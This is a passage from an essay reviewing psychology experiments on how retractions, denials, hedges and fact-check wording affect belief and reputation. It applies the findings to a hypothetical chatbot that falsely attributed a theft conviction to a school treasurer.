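The timing of the ratings looked like a more promising explanation at first, but the evidence for it is mixed. The claim about the dog did lasting damage when people rated John once at the end, and none when they rated him repeatedly. But the affair and the tree did no detectable lasting damage even with a single rating at the end. Cohen and colleagues' results also fit this explanation poorly. The gap between cleared and unaccused candidates was largest in the first ratings, which participants gave straight after reading the refutation, when it should have been most influential.

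The nature of the act may matter. Readers who still believed the claim gave John an average likability of 2.98 in the dog experiment, compared with 3.77 for the affair and 3.80 for the tree. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that cruelty may reveal more about character than dishonesty does, or that extreme acts are harder to forgive even after a retraction. They call this speculative, and Ecker and Rodricks' null result concerned a man hitting a woman, which is also a serious act. If cruelty were the main factor, the theft accusation against Reed might do less harm after a correction, but bribery and fraud were among the accusations that damaged the fictional politicians.

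The tasks also differed in how much readers had to follow. People reading about John saw 27 statements about one man, most of them harmless, while Cohen and colleagues' participants saw two posts about each of 27 people. The researchers suggest that following so many people leaves less attention for revising an impression, so the emotional accusation has more influence. They also think this task is closer to ordinary social media use. A parent who has just asked a chatbot about the treasurer is probably concentrating harder than someone scrolling through posts, at least during the conversation.

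A better correction doesn't explain why John recovered, because he got only a one-line denial. The politicians got a refutation from a trusted source, with an account of how the mistake arose.

### Believing the correction without forgiving the person

A company that tested its notice only by asking parents whether Reed had a conviction would miss the kind of damage that Thorson found.

The experiments on John show a weaker version of this difference. Besides rating his likability, participants answered seven questions that measured how far they still relied on the retracted claim. In the dog experiment, 12% of the claim's effect on their answers remained after the retraction, compared with about 20% of its effect on likability. In the affair experiment, the figures were 6% and 20%, though neither remaining effect was statistically significant. Some of the seven questions asked for moral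 judgments, such as whether John should be ashamed of himself, so the answers don't measure belief alone. The results still point in the same direction as Thorson's.

Direct questions may not reveal some effects. Ecker and Rodricks found tentative evidence that the retracted allegation affected how people rated the student's face, even though it had no effect on their ratings of his character. *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes experiments with implicit measures, which record spontaneous reactions instead of stated opinions. Participants often kept reacting to photographs of a person in line with a false first impression after they had stopped believing it. It is uncertain how much this matters outside a laboratory. A parent who feels faintly uneasy about Reed might still vote for Reed as treasurer, or might just as easily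 vote for the other candidate without quite knowing why.

A correction can also change belief but not attitude because the claim never changed the attitude much. Coppock (2023) tested real misinformation and fact-checks during the 2020 US election, on average thirteen days after the misinformation appeared online. The misinformation raised false belief by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the fact-checks lowered it by 10.5. Both had very small effects on attitudes towards politicians and political organisations. Most people had presumably made up their minds about those politicians long before.

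Readers judge the fictional candidates from only a biography and two posts, so the experiments probably exaggerate how much an accusation changes opinions of someone people already know. Parents who have worked with Reed for years may react more like voters with settled opinions, while a newly arrived family has little except the chatbot's answer to go on. For most private individuals, the people who look them up with a chatbot will tend to be strangers.

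Attitudes also aren't always slower to change than beliefs. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes a growing body of research in which facts and arguments changed people's views on policy and even their preferences between candidates. Besides withdrawing the claim, a notice about Reed could give readers an accurate reason to think well of Reed, although these experiments on retracted accusations did not test that.

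### How fast a correction fades

The effect of a correction may fade over time. In the election study, Coppock found that 66% of the fact-checks' initial effect on belief remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. If those proportions applied to the average reduction of 10.5 points, about seven points would remain after one week and five after more than two weeks.

The accusation and the refutation both fade, and the person's reputation depends on which fades faster. Cohen and colleagues had predicted that the gap between cleared and unaccused candidates would widen over two days as people forgot the refutations. Two of their pilot studies, taken together, had shown this widening in people's choices. In the main experiment, however, the gap in ratings was the same size after two days as at the end of the first session. By the end of that session, both the harm from accusations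 and the benefit from refutations had already shrunk considerably.

In their memory test, after about half an hour, people remembered both accusations and refutations better than neutral posts on the same topics, by about the same amount. Two days later they still remembered accusations better than the matching neutral posts, but they no longer remembered refutations better. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the emotion an accusation arouses helps people remember it. If the difference keeps growing, it might eventually worsen ratings, but two days is too short to tell.

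Longer studies exist for false claims that are not about people. In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky tracked the effects of correcting common myths for up to three weeks. People held on to the correction better when it gave more explanatory detail. After one week, affirming the true fact worked better than retracting the myth, but after three weeks it did not. Adults over 65 were less likely than younger people to keep disbelieving the myths. Cohen and colleagues found that older people judged cleared candidates less harshly, but the two studies measured different things, so their findings may not conflict. Older readers may be more forgiving when they read a correction and also more likely to forget it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting could make older people more vulnerable after a longer delay.

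A company can at least do something about people forgetting a correction. Swire-Thompson (2022) cites an experiment by Wahlheim, Alexander and Peske in which people believed false claims less when they remembered the corrections, and in which reminders made their beliefs more accurate. A parent who objects to the false answer about Reed sees the chatbot's apology once, whereas a standing notice would remind that parent every time Reed's name came up. However, forgetting would also reduce the notice's benefit, which has to outweigh any harm from showing it to people new to the claim.

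## Experiments on people who learn of a claim from its denial

Everyone in those experiments read the accusation before it was withdrawn. But a parent who looks up Dana Reed only to find out where to send the trip money may come across the notice without having seen the accusation. Without the notice, that parent might never have connected Reed with theft.

Older experiments with newspaper headlines found that a bare denial can damage the reputation of someone readers have never heard of. More recent experiments with fuller corrections found little or no increase in belief among people new to the claim. However, these experiments measured how people reasoned about the claim, not how much people liked or trusted anyone.

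### Headlines about strangers

The best-known evidence is the 1981 work of Wegner and colleagues, who showed students headlines about strangers and asked for their impressions of each person. Some headlines made an accusation ("Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia"), some put it as a question, and some denied it ("Bob Talbert Not Linked with Mafia"). Others were harmless, such as a report that someone had arrived in the city. Denials did less damage than accusations, but students still thought worse of a person after a denial than after a harmless headline.

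That last comparison is the relevant one for the newcomers to Reed's case because it compares a correction-only group with a no-claim group. It concerns the students' impression of Talbert, so they need not have believed that he knew any gangsters. Kapferer, in *Denials*, likewise concludes from research on rumours that they can affect people who don't believe them.

Accounts of the question headlines differ slightly. Mayo and colleagues say they did as much harm as the accusations, while Kapferer says innuendo was clearly less persuasive than direct incrimination, though still harmful. Innuendo did harm even when its source had little credibility, so a user who thinks chatbots are unreliable may still be affected by what one suggests about Reed.

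Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that people who hear a leading question infer that the questioner had evidence for asking it, and so treat the question itself as evidence about the person answering. Questions may therefore do harm, which is a reason not to write Reed's notice like a help page, with "Was Dana Reed convicted of theft?" as the heading and "No" underneath. Anyone skimming the page would read the question first and might not read the answer.

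The headline experiments have two weaknesses as a guide to Reed's case. The students read only one line of text about Talbert, so that line affected their ratings unusually strongly. The headline also gave no reason for the denial, whereas a notice can explain that a chatbot made the story up. The 1981 finding is often cited, but nobody appears to have published a direct replication with a large modern sample, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

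### Denying something in advance

A denial might fail because it comes after people have absorbed the claim. If so, a warning given before the claim should work better. Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff tested this in 1985 by adapting an earlier experiment on false feedback.

*Belief formation, organization, and change* (Wyer and Albarracin, 2005) describes the original experiment, in which Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told some people they had done well and others they had done badly, regardless of their real performance. They then showed everyone convincing evidence that the feedback was false. People who had received good feedback still expected to do better on a similar task than people who had received bad feedback.

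Wegner and colleagues told some people in advance that the feedback would be false. It still influenced how those people judged their own ability. Because they knew from the start that the feedback was false, the effect can't be due only to people holding on to a belief they formed before the denial.

In this experiment, even a specific warning about specific feedback did not fully work. That gives some reason to doubt that a general warning on the screen, such as "This chatbot makes mistakes", would protect Reed from whatever answer follows. The experiment also suggests that opening the notice with "The following claim is false" won't make the claim harmless.

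However, the feedback was about the participants themselves, which may have made it harder to ignore. Wyer and Albarracin suggest that people try to explain surprising feedback by searching their memories for experiences that fit it. Someone told that they are bad at recognising suicide notes may recall times when they misjudged a friend's mood. Those memories are real, so they remain persuasive after the person learns that the feedback was false.

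If this explanation is right, the notice might be most likely to mislead people who already know Reed a little. A new parent has no memories of Reed to search, but a parent who has been there for some years may recall that the raffle money was late in 2023 and that Reed never explained why. After reading the notice, that parent could start to find the delay suspicious. The previous section's experiments suggest the opposite, that settled opinions protect a person, but both could be true of different acquaintances.

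Just imagining a reason for an event can make it seem more likely. In another experiment that Wyer and Albarracin describe, people read a clinical case study and explained why the patient might later have done something, such as commit suicide or give a large sum to the Peace Corps. Although the researchers had told them there was no evidence that the event had happened, they rated it as more likely than events they had not explained. A reader who wonders why a school treasurer might steal is doing much the same thing.

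### Denials in newspapers

Wyer and Albarracin describe an experiment by Gruenfeld and Wyer (1992) in which participants read statements that supposedly came from newspaper headlines. Some statements asserted things the participants were unlikely to believe, such as that members of the US Senate belonged to the Ku Klux Klan, and others denied the same things. Participants then estimated how likely the claims were to be true.

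Compared with control conditions, both kinds of headline raised belief in the claims by similar amounts. So people who read that senators did not belong to the Klan became more inclined to think that some did.

Gruenfeld and Wyer attribute the effect to the conversational inference described earlier. Readers already assume that senators don't belong to the Klan, so when a newspaper denies that they do, readers suspect it had some reason to. On this explanation, the effect depends on readers already rejecting the claim. If they consider the claim possible, the denial is informative, and they have less need to look for a hidden reason.

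It is unclear which kind of claim the accusation against Reed is. Most people would not expect a school treasurer to have a conviction for theft, so the denial might sound as odd as the one about the Klan. But they would be less sure that Reed has no conviction than they are about senators and the Klan. Wyer and Radvansky (1999) found a difference between these cases using statements about famous people. Participants could judge that "Jane Fonda acted in a movie" was true, or that a statement that she had played professional basketball was false, in about the time it took to understand the sentence. Judging whether she had ridden a motorcycle took them much longer than understanding the statement. Wyer and Albarracin infer that people often understand and remember an uncertain statement without deciding whether it is true. To readers who don't know Reed, the theft conviction is probably more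 like the motorcycle claim than the basketball claim. That would weaken the effect that Gruenfeld and Wyer found, but readers would still remember the claim without having decided whether it is true.

A follow-up, *Diana Was Not Involved in the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks!*, used 24 newspaper statements, eight of them about conspiracy theories. Participants rated how plausible each statement was, first with no source and then with the name of either a serious or a free newspaper. The ratings depended on how informative the statements were, which fits the general idea that people consider why a newspaper would print something. Participants also found official versions of events more plausible than conspiracy theories.

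This supports the 1992 result only indirectly. Everyone had read a statement before giving the first rating, so the change between ratings measures the effect of adding a newspaper's name, but not the effect of a denial on people who would otherwise have heard nothing. The 1992 result also concerned groups such as senators, and it is easier to believe that one unnamed senator has a secret than that a particular treasurer does.

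### Denied rumours on a campus

Fried and Maxwell (2006), in *Rape Rumors*, tested a more realistic kind of denial. In two studies, participants read headlines and short articles about a college they did not know, then gave their opinions on crime and safety there. Different versions presented an increase in sexual assaults at the college as a fact, a rumour, a denied rumour, or a proven falsehood. Participants who read the denied rumour were more concerned than those in the control conditions, but less concerned than those who read that the increase was a fact.

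Some of that extra concern may have been reasonable. A rumour of assaults might have some basis, and a college has an obvious interest in denying it, so a reader who doesn't know who is right might become a little more cautious. The company that runs a chatbot has no such interest in protecting Reed, which should make its denial more credible. But a cynical reader may suppose that Reed's lawyers demanded the notice, and trust it no more than the college's statement.

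The studies also concerned an institution's safety, and people can worry about a campus without blaming anybody. They are the closest thing to a replication of the headline experiments, because a denial again left newcomers with a worse impression than they would have had without it. The denial did less harm than the claim itself in both cases. Gruenfeld and Wyer's finding of equal effects is therefore an outlier, and not a safe basis for assuming that a denial is as bad as an accusation.

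### Fact-checks shown to new audiences

In 2020, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested whether fact-checks spread false claims to people who had not heard them. They ran three experiments with 1,718 participants in total, using claims that hardly anyone would know. They waited a week before asking questions, which gave participants time to forget the details of the fact-check. Familiarity with a claim should do the most harm once those details are forgotten.

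The small rise in their first experiment did not recur when they repeated the experiment, so they concluded that the evidence as a whole was substantially against such an effect. They advised that it is safe to repeat a false claim when correcting it, even for an audience that has never encountered it.

Prike and colleagues reached a similar result in 2023 with three experiments and 1,156 participants. One of their corrections cleared a footballer of failing a drug test, so at least one story resembled an accusation against a person. A correction on its own did not increase reliance on the false claim, either immediately or after a week. In the third experiment, readers who were given reason to distrust the correction relied more on the false claim in their written answers, but not in their ratings.

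Written answers can produce false alarms, but that exception is what we would expect from conversational inference, since a reader who distrusts the official explanation has to find another reason for the denial. It also suggests a difficulty for a company correcting its own chatbot. The notice comes from the same source as the false accusation, and someone who has just learned that this source invents convictions may not trust its corrections much.

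The effect of delay was more worrying in a memory experiment. In *There was not, they did not*, Maciuszek and Polczyk (2017) played students a description of a house that said some objects were absent. Right afterwards, students were no more likely to report these objects as present than objects the recording hadn't mentioned. After a week, they wrongly reported 3.01 of six absent objects as present, compared with 1.84 of six unmentioned ones. The students had never heard anyone claim that the house contained these objects, so the denial alone produced the errors. However, Maciuszek and Polczyk acknowledge that mentioning an object without denying its presence might have had the same effect.

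The house experiment and the fact-checking experiments both tested people after a week, but the memory tasks were very different. The students in the house experiment had no reason to remember whether a fictional house had a porch. They also had to mark every object as present or absent, so they could answer from a vague sense of having heard about an object. A fact-check usually explains what is wrong with a claim, which gives readers something to remember besides the word "not".

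The recent experiments are larger and more careful than the headline studies and are better evidence about belief. They do not show that the headline studies were wrong about reputation, because Wegner and colleagues asked what people thought of Bob Talbert, while nobody asked Prike's participants whether they would like the footballer. The recent experiments also used fact-checks, which give reasons, unlike headlines. No experiment has yet measured how far people would trust a named person they had never heard of, both immediately after reading an explained correction about that person and some weeks later. Without one, the best guess is that a well-explained notice would convince very few newcomers that Reed is a thief, but might make them slightly less comfortable with Reed looking after the money.

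### The rise and decline of the backfire effect

The other half of the strict question is whether a correction backfires on people who already know the accusation. Many people have heard that this happens often, largely because of one paper.

Nyhan and Reifler (2010) had students read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. For some students, the article also included a correction. In several cases, the correction increased belief in the claim among the ideological group most inclined to accept it. The most famous case was about Iraq. According to Mother Jones' *The Backfire Effect* (2008), which reported on an early version of the work, 34% of conservatives who read only the Bush administration's claims thought that Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons before the invasion, compared with 64% of conservatives who also read about an official report that there had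 been no such weapons.

The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people process information in a way that helps them reach the conclusion they want. According to *Misinformation and Its Correction*, they find evidence they like more credible and think of counterarguments to evidence they dislike. A conservative who read that Iraq had no weapons might think of several ways Iraq could have hidden them, and finish the article with more arguments for the claim than before.

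In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan later described how much the public version of this finding had come to differ from the original. He counted five experiments, conducted in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest, and the backfire effect appeared in two of them. The original conclusion was that corrections may fail and can "sometimes" make things worse for the group most likely to hold the false belief. But ABC News told its audience that people ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs.

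The effect also called for caution because it appeared in subgroups. Dividing a student sample by ideology leaves few people in each group, and large differences arise by chance more often in small groups than in large ones.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants. They chose divisive issues, on which the effect should have been easiest to find, but no correction reliably produced it. Nyhan and Reifler later worked with them on a study of a false statement by Donald Trump about crime. The correction made beliefs more accurate among both Trump's supporters and his opponents. Nyhan now considers backfire effects "extremely rare in practice".

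Reed is probably not an exception. The effect was supposed to come from a threat to people's political identity, and few people's identity depends on whether a school treasurer is a thief. Perhaps a parent who has spent a year quarrelling with Reed over the accounts would argue with the notice, as conservatives were supposed to argue with the report on Iraq, but that parent is one person among forty and probably thought badly of Reed already.

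False beliefs still last for years, which is partly why the backfire story was so appealing. In 2015, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan attributes this persistence mainly to corrections fading and politicians repeating the claims, rather than to backfire. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, the share of people who accepted that he was born in the United States rose, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level.

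Corrections also tend not to reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 US election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. If the same were true of an accusation against a private individual, most readers of the correction could be people who had never heard the accusation. That would be a much more serious problem for Reed than backfire, because the correction would reach few of the people who think Reed is a thief and would introduce the idea to others.

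### How many newcomers are too many

A simple calculation shows when that problem becomes serious enough to outweigh the benefit. Let *u* be the damage to a person's reputation when the accusation stands uncorrected, and *c* the damage that remains after a correction. Each person who had heard the accusation and then reads the correction recovers *u* − *c*. Let *n* be the damage done in the mind of each newcomer who learns of the accusation from the correction. If *h* people of the first kind and *m* newcomers read it, the correction does net harm when

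*m* × *n* > *h* × (*u* − *c*), or equivalently *m*/*h* > (*u* − *c*)/*n*.

Of Mickelberg and colleagues' three experiments in 2025, only the one in which John supposedly kicked his dog found clear lasting damage. It provides real figures for *u* and *c*. The retraction cut John's loss of likability from 1.51 points to 0.31, a recovery of about 1.2 points. The experiment had no correction-only group, so it gives no figure for *n*. If we assume that newcomers end up where people who read both messages did, with a loss of 0.31, the break-even ratio is 1.2/0.31, or about 3.9 newcomers for each person who had heard the accusation. For forty parents, that is about 155 newcomers, so a notice that reached two thousand newcomers would do far more harm than good.

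The answer changes completely with other assumptions about *n*:

| Assumed loss per newcomer, in likability points | Newcomers per corrected reader at break-even | Newcomers at break-even for forty parents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.51, as much as the accusation itself | 0.8 | 32 |
| 0.31, as much as remains after a retraction | 3.9 | 155 |
| 0.05, a small effect chosen for illustration | 24 | 960 |
| 0 | No threshold | No limit |

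The first row applies Gruenfeld and Wyer's result for belief to likability, and is almost certainly too pessimistic. The last row follows the overall conclusion of Ecker and colleagues, which also concerns belief. If *n* is zero, the company could show the notice to the whole country without harming Reed on this measure, but even a tiny loss per newcomer would add up across that many readers.

Suppose newcomers' opinion falls by exactly the damage that remains after a retraction. The ratio then depends only on the share of the damage that a correction leaves behind, so the figure of 3.9 is not tied to other details of the dog experiment. A correction that leaves a fifth of the damage gives a ratio of four, and one that leaves a quarter gives three. The affair experiment also gives about 3.9, and the immediate ratings of Cohen and colleagues' politicians give about 2.8. But these ratios all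 rest on the same assumption, so their agreement is no evidence for it. Newcomers' opinion might fall less than that of people who once believed the claim, because newcomers never drew any conclusions from it. Or they might be more suspicious, because they don't know why the subject came up.

The ratio also includes only people who read the correction. Suppose a thousand people saw the accusation and, as with the election fact-checks, 3% of them saw the correction. The correction would help thirty people, and with *n* at 0.31, only about 116 newcomers would cancel the benefit. A chatbot company may be able to do better than a newspaper if it has kept its conversation logs, because it can send the correction directly to the accounts that received the false answer without creating newcomers.

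Even without the notice, some newcomers would have received the false accusation from the chatbot. With *n* at 0.31, the notice is better for newcomers as a group if more than about one in five of them would have.

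## Experiments on the wording of a correction

A company has little control over how many newcomers read its notice about Dana Reed, but it can choose the wording. Psychologists have tested several possible wordings, usually comparing two at a time and often using sentences about topics such as houses or honey rather than crimes.

In these experiments, the most useful addition to a correction was another reason for the event that the accusation seemed to explain. Adding "allegedly" to an accusation hardly softened it, and turning a fact-check's headline into a question made no detectable difference. The evidence on the word "not" is harder to apply because the main experiments each compared "not" with something different.

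### When readers lose the "not"

In 2004, Mayo and colleagues tested whether people forget the "not" in a sentence more easily when the word after it has no ready opposite. They first asked Hebrew speakers for the opposites of various traits. Most people gave "messy" for "tidy" and "tidy" for "messy", so both counted as having a ready opposite. For "responsible", more than 80% couldn't think of one or wrote "not responsible", so it counted as having none.

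A different group of 224 students read descriptions such as "Tom is not responsible" and judged whether various behaviours fitted them. After five minutes of word puzzles, they took a surprise test in which they saw the behaviours again and wrote down the original descriptions from memory. They dropped the "not" from 38% of the negated traits that had no ready opposite and 14% of those that had one. In another 13% of cases with a ready opposite, they kept the meaning but wrote the opposite, such as "cold" for "not warm".

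Some of these errors may have been guesses. A student who remembered only that the description concerned responsibility might have written "responsible" as the simplest answer. Students made the reverse mistake, adding a "not", with only 6% of the plain descriptions of such traits. The direction of the error matters more for Reed than its cause, because a parent who has forgotten the notice's exact wording is more likely to drop a "not" than to add one.

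Nearly all of the twelve traits without a ready opposite were attractive ones, such as "talented" and "trustworthy", so a student who forgot the "not" usually ended up with too good an opinion of Tom. We can't tell from this experiment whether people remember the "not" better when it clears someone of a crime, or worse because the crime is so vivid.

Half of the students saw a plain description on a red background, which meant that it was false, instead of reading the word "not". For traits without a ready opposite, these students forgot that the description was false 30% of the time, compared with 45% for students who read "not". For traits with a ready opposite, they forgot 19% of the time, compared with 10%. If a company left the old answer about Reed on the screen in a red box marked "incorrect", this evidence suggests that a fair number of readers would remember the answer but forget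 that it was marked incorrect.

Maciuszek and Polczyk found that people who are told an object was not in a house can remember it as present a week later, and their detailed results suggest when this matters most. The 68-second recording had one version with ordinary objects, such as mirrors and lamps, and another with odd ones, such as a crane and barbed wire. The table gives the average number of objects, out of six, that students wrongly reported as present a week later.

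| Kind of object | The recording denied it | The recording never mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.15 | 2.56 |
| Odd | 2.88 | 1.17 |

People assume a house has mirrors without being told, so denying it can do little to strengthen that belief, but few would imagine barbed wire in a house unless somebody mentioned it. The denial made students report odd objects nearly as often as ordinary ones. A theft conviction is unusual for a school treasurer, which suggests that Reed's notice could do more harm than one denying something readers already half expected.

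Only 81 students took the delayed test, but Maciuszek and Polczyk found the same kind of error in five- and six-year-olds after one day. They also found it in an experiment about a person driving a car, where the recording denied actions instead of objects. Denying an action is closer to a sentence like "Reed did not take the money".

### When an explicit "not" helps

These results seem to favour leaving "not" out of a correction. Weil, Schul and Mayo (2019) appear to recommend the opposite in *Correction of Evident Falsehood Requires Explicit Negation*, and two of them also worked on the 2004 experiments.

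Five experiments tested whether people who read an obvious falsehood correct it in their heads. Participants read one sentence from each of several sets, such as "honey is made by butterflies", "honey is not made by butterflies" and "honey is made out of nectar". In the last experiment, 448 people said whether they had a good or bad feeling about each sentence, or about a man pictured with it. They then spent two minutes looking for a character in a crowded cartoon before rating how sure they were that certain words had appeared earlier, from 1 (certainly new) to 8 (certainly old).

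| Sentence type | Rating for the false word ("butterflies") | Rating for the true word ("bees"), which never appeared |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | 5.55 | 3.94 |
| The same statement with "not" | 5.33 | 4.06 |
| Related true statement | | 3.89 |

If the false statement had made people think of bees, they should have been more inclined to believe they had seen the word. But they were hardly more inclined than people who had read about nectar, although nearly everyone knows where honey comes from and participants clearly disliked the false statements. The explicit "not" slightly raised the rating for the true word and slightly lowered it for the false one. Across all five experiments, ratings for a false statement and its negation never differed by more than about a quarter of a point on the eight-point scale.

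The findings are compatible because each study made a different comparison. Weil and colleagues compared a denial with a falsehood that nobody had contradicted. Maciuszek and Polczyk compared a denial with silence. Mayo and colleagues compared denials of traits that have ready opposites with denials of traits that don't. A denial can therefore be better than an unanswered accusation but worse than never raising the subject. Weil and colleagues' figures support this. In an earlier experiment, people rated the false word 5.18 after a sentence that negated it, but 3.67 when no sentence had contained it. That rating measures memory for a word, not belief, but it shows that negating a word doesn't make people forget it.

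In another experiment, which Mayo and colleagues published in 2014, people who correctly denied a detail about an object in a film, such as that a carpet was blue, later remembered the object itself less well. This need not conflict with people falsely remembering a porch that never existed, because the carpet was real and only its colour was in question.

The honey result applies less clearly to Reed. Readers of the honey sentences already knew the truth, so a "not" could bring it to mind. A parent who reads that Reed has no conviction for theft has no such fact to recall, only perhaps a general assumption that treasurers are honest, so the notice would have to supply the true fact. The combined evidence favours a notice that explicitly calls the answer false and then replaces it with a positive statement, although none of these experiments tested that combination on an accusation.

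Mayo and colleagues similarly suggested in 2004 that a defence lawyer would do better to argue that the evidence was part of a conspiracy against the defendant than to argue that it was invalid, because the conspiracy gives jurors a story in which the defendant is innocent. They didn't test this, and a jury that found the conspiracy far-fetched might trust the lawyer less. But a company can offer a more believable story, that chatbots make things up.

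### "Allegedly" and other hedges

Journalists write "allegedly" partly to avoid declaring someone guilty. *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence* (Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such wording protects the person accused. The 32 German participants looked at photographs of strangers while hearing a sentence about each one. Some sentences were neutral, such as one about a woman showing a new collection to a customer. Others described bad behaviour as fact ("He bullied his apprentice") or as gossip ("He is believed to have bullied his apprentice"). Participants saw each face and heard its sentence six times, and later judged the people from their photographs alone.

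| What participants had heard | Likability (1 to 5) | Share of judgments that were negative |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 3.38 | 7% |
| Bad behaviour, as a fact | 1.82 | 95% |
| Bad behaviour, as gossip | 1.84 | 93% |

The hedges had almost no effect. In a second experiment, 24 people made negative judgments 92% of the time for both facts and gossip. Their recorded brain activity also didn't differ between the two at the stage when people usually evaluate something emotionally. The first experiment was too small to show that facts and gossip had the same effect on judgments, but the second gave moderate statistical support for no difference.

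In the second experiment, participants rated the gossip as less trustworthy than the facts, so they had not simply failed to understand the hedges. A separate group had done the same with the sentences from the first experiment, but the gap was only about a point, 5.70 against 6.65 on a scale from 1 to 11. People still found the gossip fairly believable, which makes it less surprising that they held it against the person. Some of the acts were also extreme. Most of us would keep our distance from a woman who was said to have drowned her baby, even if we thought the story was probably untrue.

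Participants may also have remembered the act and forgotten the "allegedly", as Mayo and colleagues' students forgot the "not". Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether people ignored the hedge when they heard it or forgot it afterwards. *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility* reports that doubts about a news outlet did not stop its stories from affecting how participants judged the people it covered either.

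An answer stating that Reed "has reportedly been convicted of theft" would therefore probably do about as much damage as one without "reportedly". The effect of hedging a correction is harder to predict, because Baum and colleagues hedged only accusations. Suppose a notice states that the claim about Reed "may be inaccurate". If readers generally ignore hedges, they might read this as a firm statement that the claim is inaccurate, and the notice would work as well as any other. But they might instead treat "may be inaccurate" as one more weak qualifier attached to a memorable accusation. I think a hurried reader is more likely to do the latter, but the experiment doesn't directly support either possibility.

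### A denial or another reason for the event

If people keep believing a false claim because it explains something, a good alternative explanation should lead them to give it up. Nyhan and Reifler tested this in *Displacing misinformation about events*, using an accusation against a person. In October 2012, about 1,000 Americans read a series of short news dispatches about Don Swensen, a fictional Alaska state senator who had suddenly resigned.

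One group learned only that Swensen had resigned and wouldn't comment. The other three groups also read that prosecutors had charged one of Swensen's biggest donors with embezzlement and tax fraud, that unconfirmed reports linked the senator to bribery, and that reporters had seen a staff member shredding documents. One of these three groups read nothing more. Another also read that Swensen denied the rumours, was leaving for personal reasons, and had a letter from prosecutors confirming that they were not investigating him. The last group read the same denial and letter, and also learned that Swensen was about to become a university president and had been unable to announce it earlier.

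After some word puzzles, everyone gave their opinion of Swensen.

| What people read | Opinion of Swensen (1 to 6, higher is better) | Belief that he took bribes or broke the law (1 to 5) | Belief that he resigned over an investigation (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation only | 2.75 | 2.86 | |
| Rumours | 2.17 | 3.65 | 3.46 |
| Rumours and denial | 2.36 | 3.41 | 3.21 |
| Rumours, denial and new job | 2.83 | 2.93 | 2.87 |

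Even backed by a letter from prosecutors, the denial recovered about a third of the favour Swensen had lost, an effect too small to be statistically significant. Still, it helped on every measure rather than backfiring. When the correction also mentioned his new job, people thought as well of him as if they had never read the rumours, as far as the experiment could tell.

Mentioning Swensen's new job helped less when Nyhan and Reifler weighted the answers to make the sample resemble the American population. It still reduced belief that he had committed crimes by 0.36 points more than the denial alone did. But the other two differences between the group told about the job and the group given only the denial were no longer statistically significant, and the group told about the job rated him 0.20 points lower than the group that read no rumours.

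The news of a university presidency may also have raised people's opinion of Swensen whether or not it filled a gap in the story, because universities don't usually hire crooks. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge this problem for the favourability ratings, but think it is less clear why the job would change beliefs about crime. One possible reason is that readers assumed the university had checked his background. A less flattering explanation, such as a move to be near his parents, would have been a cleaner test.

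The denial also didn't explain the sudden departure or the shredded documents, and "personal reasons" is what politicians say when they don't want to give the real reason. This may be why the denial repaired only a third of the damage, while a one-line retraction repaired about four fifths in Mickelberg's experiment on the man accused of kicking his dog. Even the people who heard about the new job rated it "somewhat likely", on average, that Swensen had resigned because of an investigation.

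A weak correction can do more harm than good if it reaches many newcomers, meaning people who hadn't heard the claim. If newcomers lose as much regard for Swensen as people who saw both messages, his denial does net harm once it reaches one newcomer for every two people who had heard the rumours, or about twenty newcomers if forty parents had heard them. Newcomers would probably lose less regard for him than that, because those who read only the denial wouldn't know about the donor or the shredded documents.

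If Reed stepped down as treasurer in the middle of the school year, parents who had read the chatbot's answer would connect it to the resignation. The school could then say why Reed left. But Swensen had an impressive job to announce, and Reed might have left because of an illness or a divorce. Giving the true reason would repair Reed's reputation but take away some of Reed's privacy, so Reed should decide whether the school gives it.

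### Headlines, labels and order

CrossCheck, a group of French newsrooms that checked rumours during the 2017 presidential election, wrote its headlines as questions, such as "Was Emmanuel Macron wearing an earpiece during the May 3rd debate?" It hoped questions would make readers curious and would avoid repeating the rumours as statements.

Fazio, Hong and Pillai (2023), in *Combatting rumours around the French election*, compared question headlines with plain denials, such as "Emmanuel Macron was not wearing an earpiece". In their first experiment, American adults rated the accuracy of ten rumours from 0 to 10, read a fact-check of one of them and then rated that rumour again. The main analysis covered the 176 people whose rumour was entirely false. Their average rating fell from 4.02 to 1.97 under a question headline and from 4.34 to 1.69 under a denial, and the two drops did not differ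 to a statistically significant degree. The type of headline also made no difference to what people remembered from the article, and a second experiment found no effect of headline type.

The first experiment could reliably detect only a difference of 1.5 points or more, which is large compared with the total drop of about 2.4 points. Its results are consistent with anything from an advantage of about 1.6 points for the denial to one of about 0.4 points for the question. This is fairly good evidence that CrossCheck's questions were not much better than denials, and weaker evidence that they were just as good.

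The experiment also doesn't show that question headlines are safe for Reed, because all the participants had already come across the rumour and had a full article of about 250 words to read. A question may mislead even people who know the answer. Mayo and colleagues describe an experiment by Fiedler and colleagues in which people watched a video of an apartment, were asked about certain objects, and correctly said they had not been there. Twenty minutes later, they were more likely to "recognise" those objects than other absent objects they had not been asked about.

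Other design features had little effect in Fazio and colleagues' experiments. Showing the logos of four or seven newsrooms instead of one did not make the fact-checks more effective. Right after finishing the article, only about two thirds of readers could say whether its label had been "True", "False" or "Attention", which CrossCheck used for exaggerated or misleading claims. A third would have been right by guessing. A small "False" label beside the answer about Reed would therefore be a poor substitute for a sentence stating that the answer is false.

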